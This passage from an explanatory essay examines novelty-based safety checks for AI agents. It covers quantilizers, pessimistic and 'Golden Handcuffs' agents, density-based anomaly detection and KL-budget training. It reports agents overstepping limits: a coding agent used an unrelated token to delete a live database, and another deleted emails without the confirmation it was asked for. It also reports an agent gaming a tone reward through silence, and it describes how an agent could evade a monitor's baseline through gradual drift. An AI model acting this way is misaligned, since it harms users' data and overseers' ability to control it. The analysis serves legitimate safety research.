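The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger *q* were not much better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The theoretical guarantee applied only in Video Pinball.

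One possible explanation is a shortage of data. The best 1% of 380 pinball recordings is about four, compared with about 38 in Hopper. Carey points out that the networks only approximate a true quantilizer, because they learn from a sample of the base distribution. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines is true only of the maximizers. On two of these three tasks, copying people and ignoring the reward would have worked better.

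### Pessimism about events that have never happened

A quantilizer needs a base probability for every action, but the agent that Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* needs only a mentor it can call on. They wanted it to avoid kinds of failure that its designers hadn't thought of or couldn't define.

The agent considers an infinite list of world-models, one of which is assumed to be correct. It gives each model a starting probability, which it updates by Bayes' rule as it gains experience. Before acting, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β, such as 95%. It scores each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and follows the plan that scores highest.

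Such an agent would explore very little on its own, so the mentor does the exploring. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would get. If this estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate for itself by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every plan has a worst case of zero, the lowest possible reward.

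Cohen and Hutter proved that in the long run the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. Their main safety result applies to any event *E* that a program can recognize within certain limits on time and memory. With a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 1, the agent will never make *E* happen unless the mentor has already done so.

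The proof uses a second model of the world, a twin that is identical to the true world until *E* happens and gives zero reward forever after. As long as *E* hasn't happened, both models predict everything the agent has seen equally well, so no evidence can lower the twin's probability relative to the true model's. If the twin has a probability of 1%, any β above 99% guarantees that the agent considers it. The worst case for an action that causes *E* is then zero reward, so the agent will choose a different action or defer.

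The probability that the guarantee fails is at most

(1 − β) / (*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the initial probability of the true model and *c* is the twin's initial probability divided by *w*. If the true model starts at 1% and its twin is a thousand times less probable, then 99% confidence requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time at the start, so that the true model is already quite probable when the agent takes over.

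An advantage of this design is that the mentor doesn't have to recognize danger. A person who watches an agent and blocks harmful actions may not realize that a complicated sequence of actions will end badly. But the same person may be very unlikely to carry out that sequence themselves, because it is complicated. Cohen and Hutter's result requires only that the mentor be unlikely to carry it out.

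Their agent avoids first occurrences, but it may frequently take actions that the mentor takes only rarely. In one of their examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns 1 point and tails earns half a point. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. A server agent could do harm in the same way, by routinely using a shortcut that an administrator uses only occasionally.

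The agent is also impractical. Cohen and Hutter gave a workable algorithm only for very simple sets of models, and their performance results don't indicate how quickly the agent matches its mentor. They also cite experiments from 2003 in which an extreme form of pessimism did more harm than good.

### How the Golden Handcuffs agent works

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen published a simpler design in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. It replaces the worst-case calculation with an imagined penalty.

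The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but in some of its world-models the reward can be as low as −*L*, where *L* is a large number that the designer chooses. After a long run of good rewards, the agent becomes confident that they will continue as long as things stay as they are. It then has very little to gain from trying something new and, according to its models, a great deal to lose.

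The agent considers every environment that a computer program can simulate, and each additional bit of program length halves the environment's initial probability. These environments include twins of the kind that Cohen and Hutter used, which behave normally until *E* happens and then give −*L* forever. The agent has no evidence against these twins before *E* happens, and they start to affect its predictions when *E* happens or is about to happen.

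Let *p* be the probability the agent assigns to such a permanent penalty. Its expected future reward, scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1, is then at most

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−*L*) = 1 − (*L* + 1)*p*.

A mentor chooses the next action whenever the predicted value falls to −1 or below, and keeps control until the value rises above −1. The formula implies that the mentor must take over once *p* reaches 2/(*L* + 1). For example, if *L* = 1,999, a 0.1% chance of a permanent penalty is enough.

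Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. This happens with probability *t*^(−1/3) at step *t*, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. Each turn lasts ln *t* / (6(1 − γ)) steps, so turns get longer over time. Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the share of time under mentors approaches zero, but it can fall slowly. At the millionth step, which the server agent would reach after a hundred days, mentors would be in control about 19% of the time if γ is 0.9, and about 70% if it is 0.99.

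### Novelty as a short description

Ebtekar and Cohen show that the agent's trigger responds to a precise kind of novelty, even though the agent has no separate novelty detector. They use stopping complexity, the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning and halts exactly at the present moment.

Suppose the server agent's audit log has just disappeared for the first time. A short program can pick out this moment by halting when the log first disappears. A program that picks out an uneventful moment may have to count to its step number, such as 483,217, and storing an arbitrary number that large takes about 19 bits, plus a few more to mark where it ends. A moment is novel in this sense if a short description distinguishes it from everything that came before, so a lower stopping complexity, meaning a shorter program that halts at that moment, indicates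 greater novelty. The reference distribution is the history of the agent and its mentors, and the designer doesn't have to choose which features to compare because the measure covers all possible programs.

This also explains why the agent doesn't keep stopping. Ebtekar and Cohen define a moment's stopping probability as the chance that a program made of random bits halts there. A program can halt only once in a given history, so the stopping probabilities in that history add up to less than 1. Fewer than a thousand moments can therefore have a stopping probability of 0.1% or more. They prove that the agent hands over whenever the stopping probability is at least a constant divided by *L* + 1, so a larger *L* makes the agent treat more moments as novel.

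### The two guarantees

The first guarantee concerns performance. Let *V*(τ) be the expected future reward in the real world if mentor τ were in charge from now on, and *V*(GH) the agent's own. For any ε > 0,

E[number of steps *t* ≤ *T* at which max *V*(τ) − *V*(GH) ≥ ε] / *T*^(2/3 + ε) → 0 as *T* → ∞.

The agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. This comparison leaves out mentors that the agent hardly ever tries. Cohen and Hutter's result covered only one mentor and gave no rate.

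The second guarantee concerns safety. Let *K*(*E*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can decide whether *E* has just happened. There is a constant *C*, the same for every event, such that if

*L* ≥ 2^(*K*(*E*) + *C*),

the optimizing part of the agent never triggers *E* until a mentor has triggered it. The exponent comes from the twins. A twin's program needs about *K*(*E*) extra bits to recognize the event, so its probability is roughly 2^(−*K*(*E*)) of what it would otherwise be, and *L* has to be large enough to make up for that.

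This guarantee holds in every possible history, not just with high probability. It also covers early repetitions of *E*. If *L* is a thousand times the required minimum, mentors must cause the first 36 occurrences of *E* before the optimizer can cause one. This gradual buildup of precedent is desirable because one harmless occurrence is weak evidence of safety.

### The price of a large *L*

Each additional bit in the description of *E* doubles the required *L*. An event that takes 20 bits to describe requires an *L* of about a million times 2^*C*, and one that takes 30 bits requires about a billion times 2^*C*. These are very short descriptions. Twelve characters of text, at eight bits each, take 96 bits and require an *L* of about 8 × 10^28 times 2^*C*.

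A larger *L* also allows more deferrals. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that over the agent's whole life, the expected number of times the safety trigger hands control to a mentor is at most

*L*/(1 − γ) × ln(1/*w*),

where *w* is again the initial probability of the true environment. The total is finite even if the agent runs forever, which is a remarkable result. But the limit grows in proportion to *L*, so an additional bit of event complexity doubles it too. Suppose *L* is a million, γ is 0.99 and the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe. The limit is then about 69 billion deferrals, or 19,000 years of work for the server agent. The actual number could be much smaller, since this is only an upper limit.

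The performance guarantee weakens even more. It relies on a bound on the agent's total squared shortfall from the best mentor over *T* steps, which includes the term 6(*L* + 1)² *T*^(2/3). Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed *T* anyway, so the bound is uninformative until *T* is greater than about 200 × *L*^6. If *L* is a million, that is more than 10^38 steps. A real agent might learn far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

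### Are the premises realistic?

The safety guarantee depends on mentors never causing the catastrophe themselves. This is a demanding assumption because the agent hands over control when something unprecedented has happened, which may well be new to the mentor too. An administrator who suddenly has to finish a database migration that the agent planned could easily make it worse. Ebtekar and Cohen recognize part of this problem, which is that each mentor inherits the consequences of what other policies have done. Once a mentor has caused *E*, the optimizer may eventually be free to cause it as well.

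The catastrophe must also have a short description in terms of the agent's actions and observations. The description only has to exist. Nobody needs to know it, which is a major advantage over a written list of forbidden actions. "The audit log no longer exists" is probably a reasonable candidate. A nightly clean-up that deletes the only good backup is much harder to describe briefly, because a program would have to work out which copies are good and tell this deletion apart from hundreds of harmless ones.

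Ebtekar and Cohen also show that the agent never takes an action that all its mentors would certainly avoid, but only if short programs can describe the mentors, which they can't do for a human administrator.

The most serious gap is that nobody can build this agent, because its calculations run over all possible programs and no computer can carry them out. According to Ebtekar and Cohen, Cohen and Hutter's methods could provide a computable version that protects against events a program can recognize quickly, but it would still be very slow. They hope that neural networks can approximate the ideal agent, citing research suggesting that networks have a similar bias toward simple explanations. They haven't tested this, and they say experiments are needed to find out whether any setting of *L* gives an acceptable balance of performance and safety.

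The guarantee might not carry over to an approximation, because the proof requires the agent to keep assigning some probability to every simple disaster that its experience hasn't ruled out. A network trained on uneventful data might assign almost no probability to such disasters and remain confident in unfamiliar situations. Prashant and colleagues warned of this kind of misplaced confidence when the environment changes. An approximation could therefore predict ordinary events very well and still lack the property that makes the ideal agent safe.

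Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without these restrictions, which a mentor may be unable to stop. Building a successor could count as an unprecedented event, but the guarantee would cover it only if the event's description were short enough for the chosen *L*.

### Safety without a measure of danger

Ebtekar and Cohen state that their agent doesn't distinguish good new events from bad ones, so some harmless actions are unavailable to it. The agent can't be the first to achieve something that has a short description and is beyond all of its mentors. This is a heavy restriction on a system that people may want for its superhuman abilities.

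The restriction follows from the proof, which gives every simple unprecedented event a twin world with the same penalty of −*L*, whether the event is a cure for a disease or the destruction of a hospital's records. The proof does not depend on what share of new events are harmful, so even if only one in a billion were, the agent would still avoid the harmless ones.

The quantilizer's limit doesn't depend on a link between novelty and danger either. It holds however harm is distributed across actions, even if only the most common action is harmful. In that case, safety depends on the assumption that the base policy does little harm on average.

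So if the mentors are safe and the catastrophe is simple enough, leaving every simple first occurrence to a mentor is enough to keep the agent from causing it. Similarly, a person who never leaves the house will never cause a car accident, although very few car journeys end in one. A strict enough rule against new actions would prevent the harmful ones even if a novelty score were almost useless for predicting which new actions are harmful.

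## Unusual compared with what

To enforce a rule against new actions, a designer must decide what counts as new. The theorems about idealized agents assume an answer. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, and the Golden Handcuffs agent compares moments in its history using every possible program. A check on a real agent has to compare particular features of an action with a particular record, so whether the action counts as new can depend on which features and record the designer chooses.

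### One command at four levels

Suppose a user asks the server agent to reset a password, and along the way the agent runs this command:

`rsync -a /data/customers/ store-14:/data/customers/`

It copies the customer database to a machine called store-14. Every night the agent runs an almost identical command that backs up the database to store-12. A designer could score the new command in at least four ways:

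| Level | What the check compares | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The characters of the command with those of past commands | Low: one digit differs from last night's backup |
| Step in the agent's history | "Copy the database" with the agent's past actions | Low: the agent does this every night |
| Trajectory | The whole task with earlier password resets | High: no earlier reset involved the database |
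| Outcome | The state of the servers afterwards with earlier states | Low if the record only counts copies of the database, high if it lists who can read them and store-14 is open to outsiders |

The copy to store-14 is probably harmless if that is the company's new backup machine, but it is a leak if outside contractors can read the machine's files. The text is the same in both cases, so checking it can't show which one is true. Text is a poor guide to harm in general, because one stray space can make a command delete a whole disk instead of a folder, while a completely rewritten script may do exactly what the old one did.

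If an agent asked to reset a password also copies the database, a check on single steps doesn't account for why it is copying, while a check on the whole trajectory can flag the copying as unrelated to the request. Trajectory checks should therefore track harm fairly well when the harm comes from the agent doing something nobody asked for. They will do worse when the agent does what the user asked but does it badly.

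Harm depends on outcomes, so novelty in outcomes should track harm best. But a check has to predict the outcome before the agent acts and describe it in terms relevant to harm, and choosing those terms requires some idea of what is harmful. For example, a designer who records who can read each copy of the database has already recognized that leaks are harmful. Even then, some new outcomes are good, such as the first month without a server failure.

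### Changing the units changes what is unusual

Even for a single number, what counts as unusual depends on how the number is described. Suppose 20% of the server agent's deletions free between 1 and 10 megabytes, and the other 80% free between 10 and 100. Probability density is the share of cases per unit of measurement. Per megabyte, the density averages 0.2/9 (about 0.022) for the small deletions and 0.8/90 (about 0.009) for the large ones. By this measure, small deletions are 2.5 times as ordinary as large ones.

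Many engineers would put file sizes on a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten is one unit. Each range is then one unit wide, and the densities are 0.2 and 0.8. Large deletions are now four times as ordinary as small ones, although the agent has deleted the same files.

In general, if *y* = *f*(*x*), where *f* is smooth and reversible, then

*p*_Y(*y*) = *p*_X(*x*) / |*f* ′(*x*)|.

Density falls where *f* stretches the scale and rises where *f* compresses it. In an extreme case, *f* is the cumulative distribution function *F*, which replaces each deletion's size *x* with the share of deletions that are no larger. The slope of *F* at *x* is the density *p*_X(*x*), so the formula gives *p*_X(*x*) / *p*_X(*x*) = 1 for every deletion. The density is constant because *F*(*x*) is a percentile, and each percentile contains 1% of the deletions. Percentiles identify a deletion as precisely as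 megabytes do, but no deletion is more unusual than any other when size is measured in percentiles.

### Why a perfect model isn't enough

Anomaly detectors sometimes fail because they model normal data poorly. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) argues that they would be unreliable even with a perfect model and unlimited data.

Le Lan and Dinh start from the principle that whether an event is anomalous depends on the event, not on how somebody records it. If so, a detector should give the same result after any continuous, reversible change of variables, since such a change loses no information. Density fails this test. For any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum, Le Lan and Dinh show how to transform a single variable so that every point's density equals its score, and that score could rank the true anomalies as the most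 normal points. Requiring the data to follow a familiar distribution, such as a bell curve, doesn't solve the problem. With two or more variables, a change of variables can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

These constructions are artificial, but the paper also gives an example with ordinary pixel colors. Nearly all the pixels in its image are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark gray. A person would pick out the white pixels as odd. However, the black pixels span a range of colors a thousand times wider than the white pixels do, so black and white have the same density. A detector using the true density would flag only the dark gray pixels.

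The proofs don't apply directly to an agent's commands, because commands are discrete and renaming one doesn't change how often it occurs. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that the choice of categories can have a similar effect. If deletions of temporary files make up 5% of the server agent's actions, they look ordinary when the log puts them in a single category. But if the log has a separate category for each of 5,000 equally common temporary files, each deletion has a probability of 0.001% and looks rare.

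### The choice of features has to carry the knowledge

The machine-learning group TransferLab replied that the principle sets too high a standard for detectors. In its example, scientists know that the states of a new particle are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except in one short interval where particles are half as common. They want to find that interval, but their instrument can only show which of two particles has the higher state. They can therefore record only each particle's percentile, the share of others below it. Percentiles are always evenly distributed, so the data look the same wherever the interval is, and no method could find it.

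A method that obeyed Le Lan and Dinh's principle would have to give the same answer even if the scientists measured the states directly with a better instrument. It would then fail at a problem that anyone could solve by drawing a histogram. According to TransferLab, reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected the paper mainly because they didn't accept the principle either.

The reply seems right about the principle, but it doesn't make density a neutral measure of what is unusual. TransferLab agrees that density depends on the description, and concludes that whoever builds the detector is responsible for choosing suitable features. Le Lan and Dinh similarly recommend stating one's prior knowledge explicitly. One way to do this is to divide the density of normal data by the density of a background distribution, which represents a guess about the anomalies. Changing variables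 multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. For a safety check, the natural background would be the distribution of harmful actions. But a designer who knew that distribution could build a good harm classifier and wouldn't need novelty as a proxy.

TransferLab also lists three assumptions that justify using the density of normal data alone. Anomalies must overlap little with normal data, be rare, and not cluster too closely. An agent that keeps making the same harmful mistake would break the third assumption, because its mistakes would form their own cluster.

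### How image detectors depend on their features

Le Lan and Dinh were partly trying to explain a result reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018). Nalisnick and colleagues trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers, which it had not been trained on. The model should have given the house numbers a lower probability density than the CIFAR-10 photographs, but it gave them a higher one.

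Nalisnick and colleagues measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and images of house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A novelty score of −log *p* would therefore have ranked the house numbers as far more normal than the kind of photographs the model was trained on. Two other types of model gave the same result, but a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 photographs. They traced the effect in a simplified version of Glow to the variance of the two sets of images and the shape of the model's density.

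Researchers have since moved from raw pixels to the features that large pretrained networks extract from an image. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls density-based detection "inherently space-dependent" and tests the hypothesis that the 2018 failure is specific to pixels. Better features help, but which ones help depends on the kind of novelty.

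Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained density models on the features of three such networks, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The scores below give the chance that a random unfamiliar image looks more novel than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Unfamiliar images | CLIP | DINOv2 | ResNet-50 |
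|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, with different classes of object | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.98 |

DINOv2 was the best at detecting new kinds of object but could barely detect corrupted images, because its developers designed its features to ignore corruption. Bhuyan could predict this from familiar data by blurring some images, adding noise and measuring how much the scores changed, but this test required knowing what kind of change to look for.

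Bhuyan runs all three detectors, puts their scores on a common scale, and uses whichever gives the strongest alarm. The combination scored at least 0.94 on four kinds of novelty. A designer could treat the four levels of the server command in the same way, but extra detectors add false alarms. If four independent checks each flag 1% of harmless actions, together they flag 3.9%. To bring the total back to 1%, each check would have to flag only about 0.25%, and would then catch fewer harmful actions.

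### When the reference is an imitation

Even with the right features, the score can mislead if the reference distribution is a guess. A designer who wants an agent to behave like a careful administrator usually can't calculate how likely that administrator would be to take each action, so the usual substitute is a model trained to imitate people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues; preprint 2024, conference paper 2025) shows how such a model can hide a dangerous departure from what people would do.

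They studied a limit that developers commonly apply when they train language models by reinforcement learning. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(agent ‖ base) = Σ *P*_agent(*x*) ln [*P*_agent(*x*) / *P*_base(*x*)],

where *x* ranges over sequences of actions. The result is in units called nats. It measures how much evidence the agent's behavior gives, on average, that it came from the agent and not from the base policy. A quantilizer limits how much likelier any action can become, while a KL budget limits an average over everything the agent does. For example, 10 nats is enough for the agent to do with certainty something that the base policy does one time in 22,000. With 20 nats, it could be something that the base policy does one time in 485 million.

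This limit is sensible if the base policy is the trusted person, because taking an action that the person would never take makes the divergence infinite. But an imitator can't learn with certainty which actions the person would never take. Suppose human administrators never delete the audit log, and an imitator trained on their work gives this action a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that always deletes the log diverges from the imitator by only 6.9 nats, even though its divergence from the administrators is infinite.

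More training data would lower that probability in familiar situations. In an unprecedented one, the imitator has no examples, and a careful imitator has to consider many things that people might do. Cohen and colleagues proved that this caution leaves a loophole. Let *E* be an event that has just happened for the first time, *U* the reward the agent tries to maximize, and *v* any value below the highest one achievable. Then some policy achieves more than *v*, and its departure from an ideal Bayesian imitator, measured in bits, is less than

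*K*(*U*) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(*v*ξ) + *d*.

Here *K* is the length of the shortest program that computes something, ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and *d* is a small constant. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

Like the Golden Handcuffs proof, this proof uses twins, but they are twins of the demonstrator rather than the world. For each model of the demonstrator, the imitator also assigns probability to a twin that behaves identically until *E* happens and then pursues the reward by any means. The two make the same predictions until *E*, so a twin whose program is 20 bits longer keeps about a millionth of the original model's probability. The agent can therefore switch to the twin's behavior for a total penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, even if no human would ever behave that way.

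The bound doesn't depend on the amount of training data. More data can only make the simplest unprecedented events stop being new, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. An agent with a budget for its whole lifetime could imitate people faithfully until something new happened, and then use the whole budget at once.

### The teacher that stopped talking

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's replies and was also the teacher's base policy. The agent earned a reward of up to 1 for each student reply, with higher rewards for a more positive tone. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (short pieces of text), and the agent had a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats. They trained four agents with the smaller budget and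 three with the larger, but discarded one of the four that had learned poorly.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the program that judged tone gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it couldn't reliably force silence, but it used nearly all of them trying and partly succeeded.

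Most of the agent's departure from Mixtral came at the start. After a few empty replies, Mixtral itself was likely to produce more, so continuing added little to the departure. This is a serious problem for a novelty check that looks at one step at a time, because behavior that was very unusual when it began soon becomes ordinary compared with what came just before. Doubling the length of the conversation halved the average departure per token, but empty replies were no less common with a total departure of 10 nats and more common with 20.

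Cohen and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11% against 89% | 4% against 96% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15% against 85% | 29% against 71% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 18% against 82% | 14% against 86% |

The teacher got worse as its budget grew. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agents with a 10-nat budget had departed further from human behavior than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but they guessed the frequency rather than measuring it.

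The paper is careful about how much its experiment supports the theorem. The result was bad but not catastrophic, and the paper describes both the base model and the training as too weak to show the full failure. The theorem also relies on the claim that policies with nearly the highest reward are simple, which the experiment didn't test because silence is simple regardless of its reward. The experiment did show an agent using a small budget to steer an imitator towards simple behavior that the people it imitates would probably not show. The theorem is about an ideal imitator that nobody can build, and real ones may have other weaknesses.

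### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It keeps every model of the demonstrator that is still reasonably probable and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. Suppose the server agent's imitator has two such models:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Pessimistic imitator |
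|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Move the archives | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Delete the audit log | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The last column adds up to only 80%. With the remaining 20%, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

If the pessimistic imitator keeps the true model of the demonstrator among its models, it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so an agent that stays within 10 nats of the imitator also stays within 10 nats of the demonstrator. A designer can make the chance of excluding the true model as small as desired by keeping enough models. Requests for help become rare in the long run, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over infinite time.

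A pessimistic imitator can only make departures look larger than they are, whereas an ordinary one can make a large departure look small. But the pessimistic agent will sometimes be unable to act until somebody helps it, and Cohen and colleagues also expect the limit to hold back superhuman performance. More importantly, nobody knows how to build a practical version. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group could leave out a model that matters.

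### Building a baseline for a language-model agent

*TraceAegis* shows what designers can do today with an agent's own records. It needs only the log of the agent's tool calls, with their inputs and outputs, and no access to the agent's reasoning. It builds a baseline in three stages:

- It arranges the tools in levels according to the order in which past tasks used them. Tools on the same level are interchangeable.
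- It splits each past task into short units. If a patient saw both an orthopedist and a psychiatrist, the visits become separate units.
- A language model writes a rule for each unit, such as "knee pain leads to orthopedics", and merges similar rules into broader ones, such as "knee or arm pain leads to orthopedics".

A new task passes if all its units have occurred before and the language model judges that the conditions in the rules hold. The baseline therefore covers both the order of the steps and their meaning.

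The researchers tested it on an agent that directs patients to clinics and another that handles a company's purchasing. For each agent they collected 1,300 normal traces (logs of tool calls) and 300 abnormal ones. Half the abnormal traces had unfamiliar, malicious sequences. The others had familiar sequences with the wrong meaning, such as sending a patient with back pain to a psychiatrist. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the results were:

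| | Clinic | Purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, unfamiliar sequence | 9 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Missed, familiar sequence with wrong meaning | 2 of 150 | 20 of 150 |
| False alarms | about 10 of 300 | about 21 of 300 |

The false-alarm counts are estimates based on the published precision, recall and accuracy, which fit a test with 300 normal traces. They correspond to false-alarm rates of about 3% and 7%. If only one clinic trace in a thousand were abnormal, about 3% of flags would be correct.

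DeepSeek-V3 missed 67 abnormal traces at the clinic and 73 in purchasing when it relied on its own judgment, but only 11 and 20 when it had the baseline. The results also depended heavily on how the baseline described the tasks. When the researchers stopped splitting tasks into units, the F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.76 with DeepSeek-V3, and from 0.95 to 0.50 with another model. The rules had become muddled, and one combined gynecology, gastroenterology and oncology visits in a single pattern.

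In a separate exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that testers had planted. In one attack, a hidden instruction made an agent perform two routine steps in a new order, writing its report before verifying its findings.

These are good results for detecting departures from a baseline, but they provide little evidence about whether novelty is a good proxy for danger. The unfamiliar sequences in the abnormal set were all malicious, and the data set has no category for harmless unfamiliar sequences. A company that adds a clinic or changes its purchasing rules will produce many of these.

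### When tasks, tools or the model change

A baseline describes an agent as it was during some past period. If the clinic opens a new department, every referral to it is unfamiliar until the baseline includes some examples. A new tool has the same effect. Replacing the agent's underlying model could be worse, because it may change how the agent does every task. Suppose a new model makes the server agent check the disk before each restart, and 3,000 of its 10,000 daily actions are restarts. If the baseline doesn't include this sequence, false alarms could rise from about a hundred a day to three thousand, although the agent has become slightly more careful.

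A threshold based on past scores doesn't prevent this, because the new sequences don't resemble the past ones. The TraceAegis experiments kept each agent's tools and workflow fixed, so they don't show how quickly its error rates would rise.

The obvious remedy, adding new behavior to the baseline, can only make the baseline more permissive if nothing is ever removed. TraceAegis is designed never to remove a relationship between tools once it has learned it, so that it doesn't forget rare but legitimate sequences. If an undetected attack that ran the report step before the verification step entered the records, TraceAegis could treat the two steps as interchangeable and allow that order from then on. It would also keep accepting a once-safe sequence after a change in the system had made it dangerous.

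Giving older behavior gradually less weight, as Denning's profiles did, avoids some of this. But a baseline that adapts to the agent can also adapt to harmful changes if they are gradual enough. If the server agent's deletions grew by 2% a day, each day's total would be only about a third above the average of the previous thirty days. After a year, the agent would be deleting almost 1,400 times as much as when it started. Comparing the agent with its original baseline would reveal the change, but it would also flag every legitimate change since then.

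## Dangerous actions that look ordinary

A novelty check misses a harmful action if the action is too similar to behavior in the reference distribution. Deletions that grow by 2% a day are one example, because each day looks much like the days before it. Harm can escape a novelty score in at least four ways:

- The agent performs a routine operation on the wrong object.
- It takes several ordinary steps that do damage together.
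- The harmful behavior is already common in the record.
- The agent's scope widens so gradually that each new action is close to the last.

All four can happen by accident, but an agent or intruder that knows the baseline may also stay within it on purpose.

### A routine operation on the wrong object

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS. The company makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent also deleted all the backups stored at the same level.

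The agent had been doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of a system. According to a blog post carried by the feed Bubbles, it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token was created for managing web domains, but it also gave permission to delete live volumes.

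The deletion took one short request. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Railway's interface required no confirmation and didn't check whether the volume belonged to staging or to the live system. Railway also kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so the newest surviving backup was three months old. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway later helped recover the data and improved its safeguards, according to a summary in the AI Incident Database.

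Whether the request looks rare depends on which log it is compared against. Deleting a volume is a standard operation at Railway, so the request would probably look ordinary in a log of all Railway customers' requests. It could look rare in PocketOS's own log, since a small company may delete volumes only occasionally. But even that log wouldn't show that this deletion was worse than any other, because a request to delete an expendable test volume would differ only in the volume's identifier, a string of characters unrelated to the volume's contents.

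Deleting an email is a clearer example of a common command. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, was deleting her inbox. According to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*, she had asked it to suggest which messages to delete or archive and told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

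Çıtak (2026) reports in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* that Yue lost more than 200 emails, whereas the AI Incident Database's page *Summer Yue* lists the event only as an attempt to delete them.

According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue's explanation is that her main inbox may have been too large. When an agent's working memory fills up, the agent compresses the contents so it can continue, and here it apparently lost the instruction to ask first. Yue had already removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive.

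The agent had also worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, and Yue had come to trust it. If the record from those weeks included deletions she had approved, another deletion would not have stood out in a check on single commands.

### Ordinary steps that do damage together

Suppose the server agent handles 50 maintenance tasks a day. In one of them it takes three steps, all of which it has taken many times before:

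| Step | Share of past tasks that include it | Effect this time |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a damaged backup so that the nightly job can replace it | 12% | Only one good backup is left |
| Delete the oldest backup to free up space | 30% | No good backup is left |
| Install an update to the customer database | 20% | The update fails and ruins the records |

None of the steps is unusual, and neither is the combination. If the steps occur independently, 0.72% of tasks include all three, or about 11 a month. In the earlier cases, the company had another good backup or the update worked. The difference this time is the state of the company's backups, which doesn't appear in a list of the agent's actions.

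Looking at longer sequences can cause the opposite problem. If an agent has 20 equally common actions and can combine them freely, there are 64 million possible six-action sequences. The server agent takes 3.65 million actions a year, so after a year about 94% of its six-action sequences would still be new. A check that flagged every new sequence would flag nearly everything the agent did. Real agents repeat themselves much more than this, which is why *TraceAegis* could learn useful patterns from clinic visits. But the more varied an agent's work is, the less significant a new sequence is.

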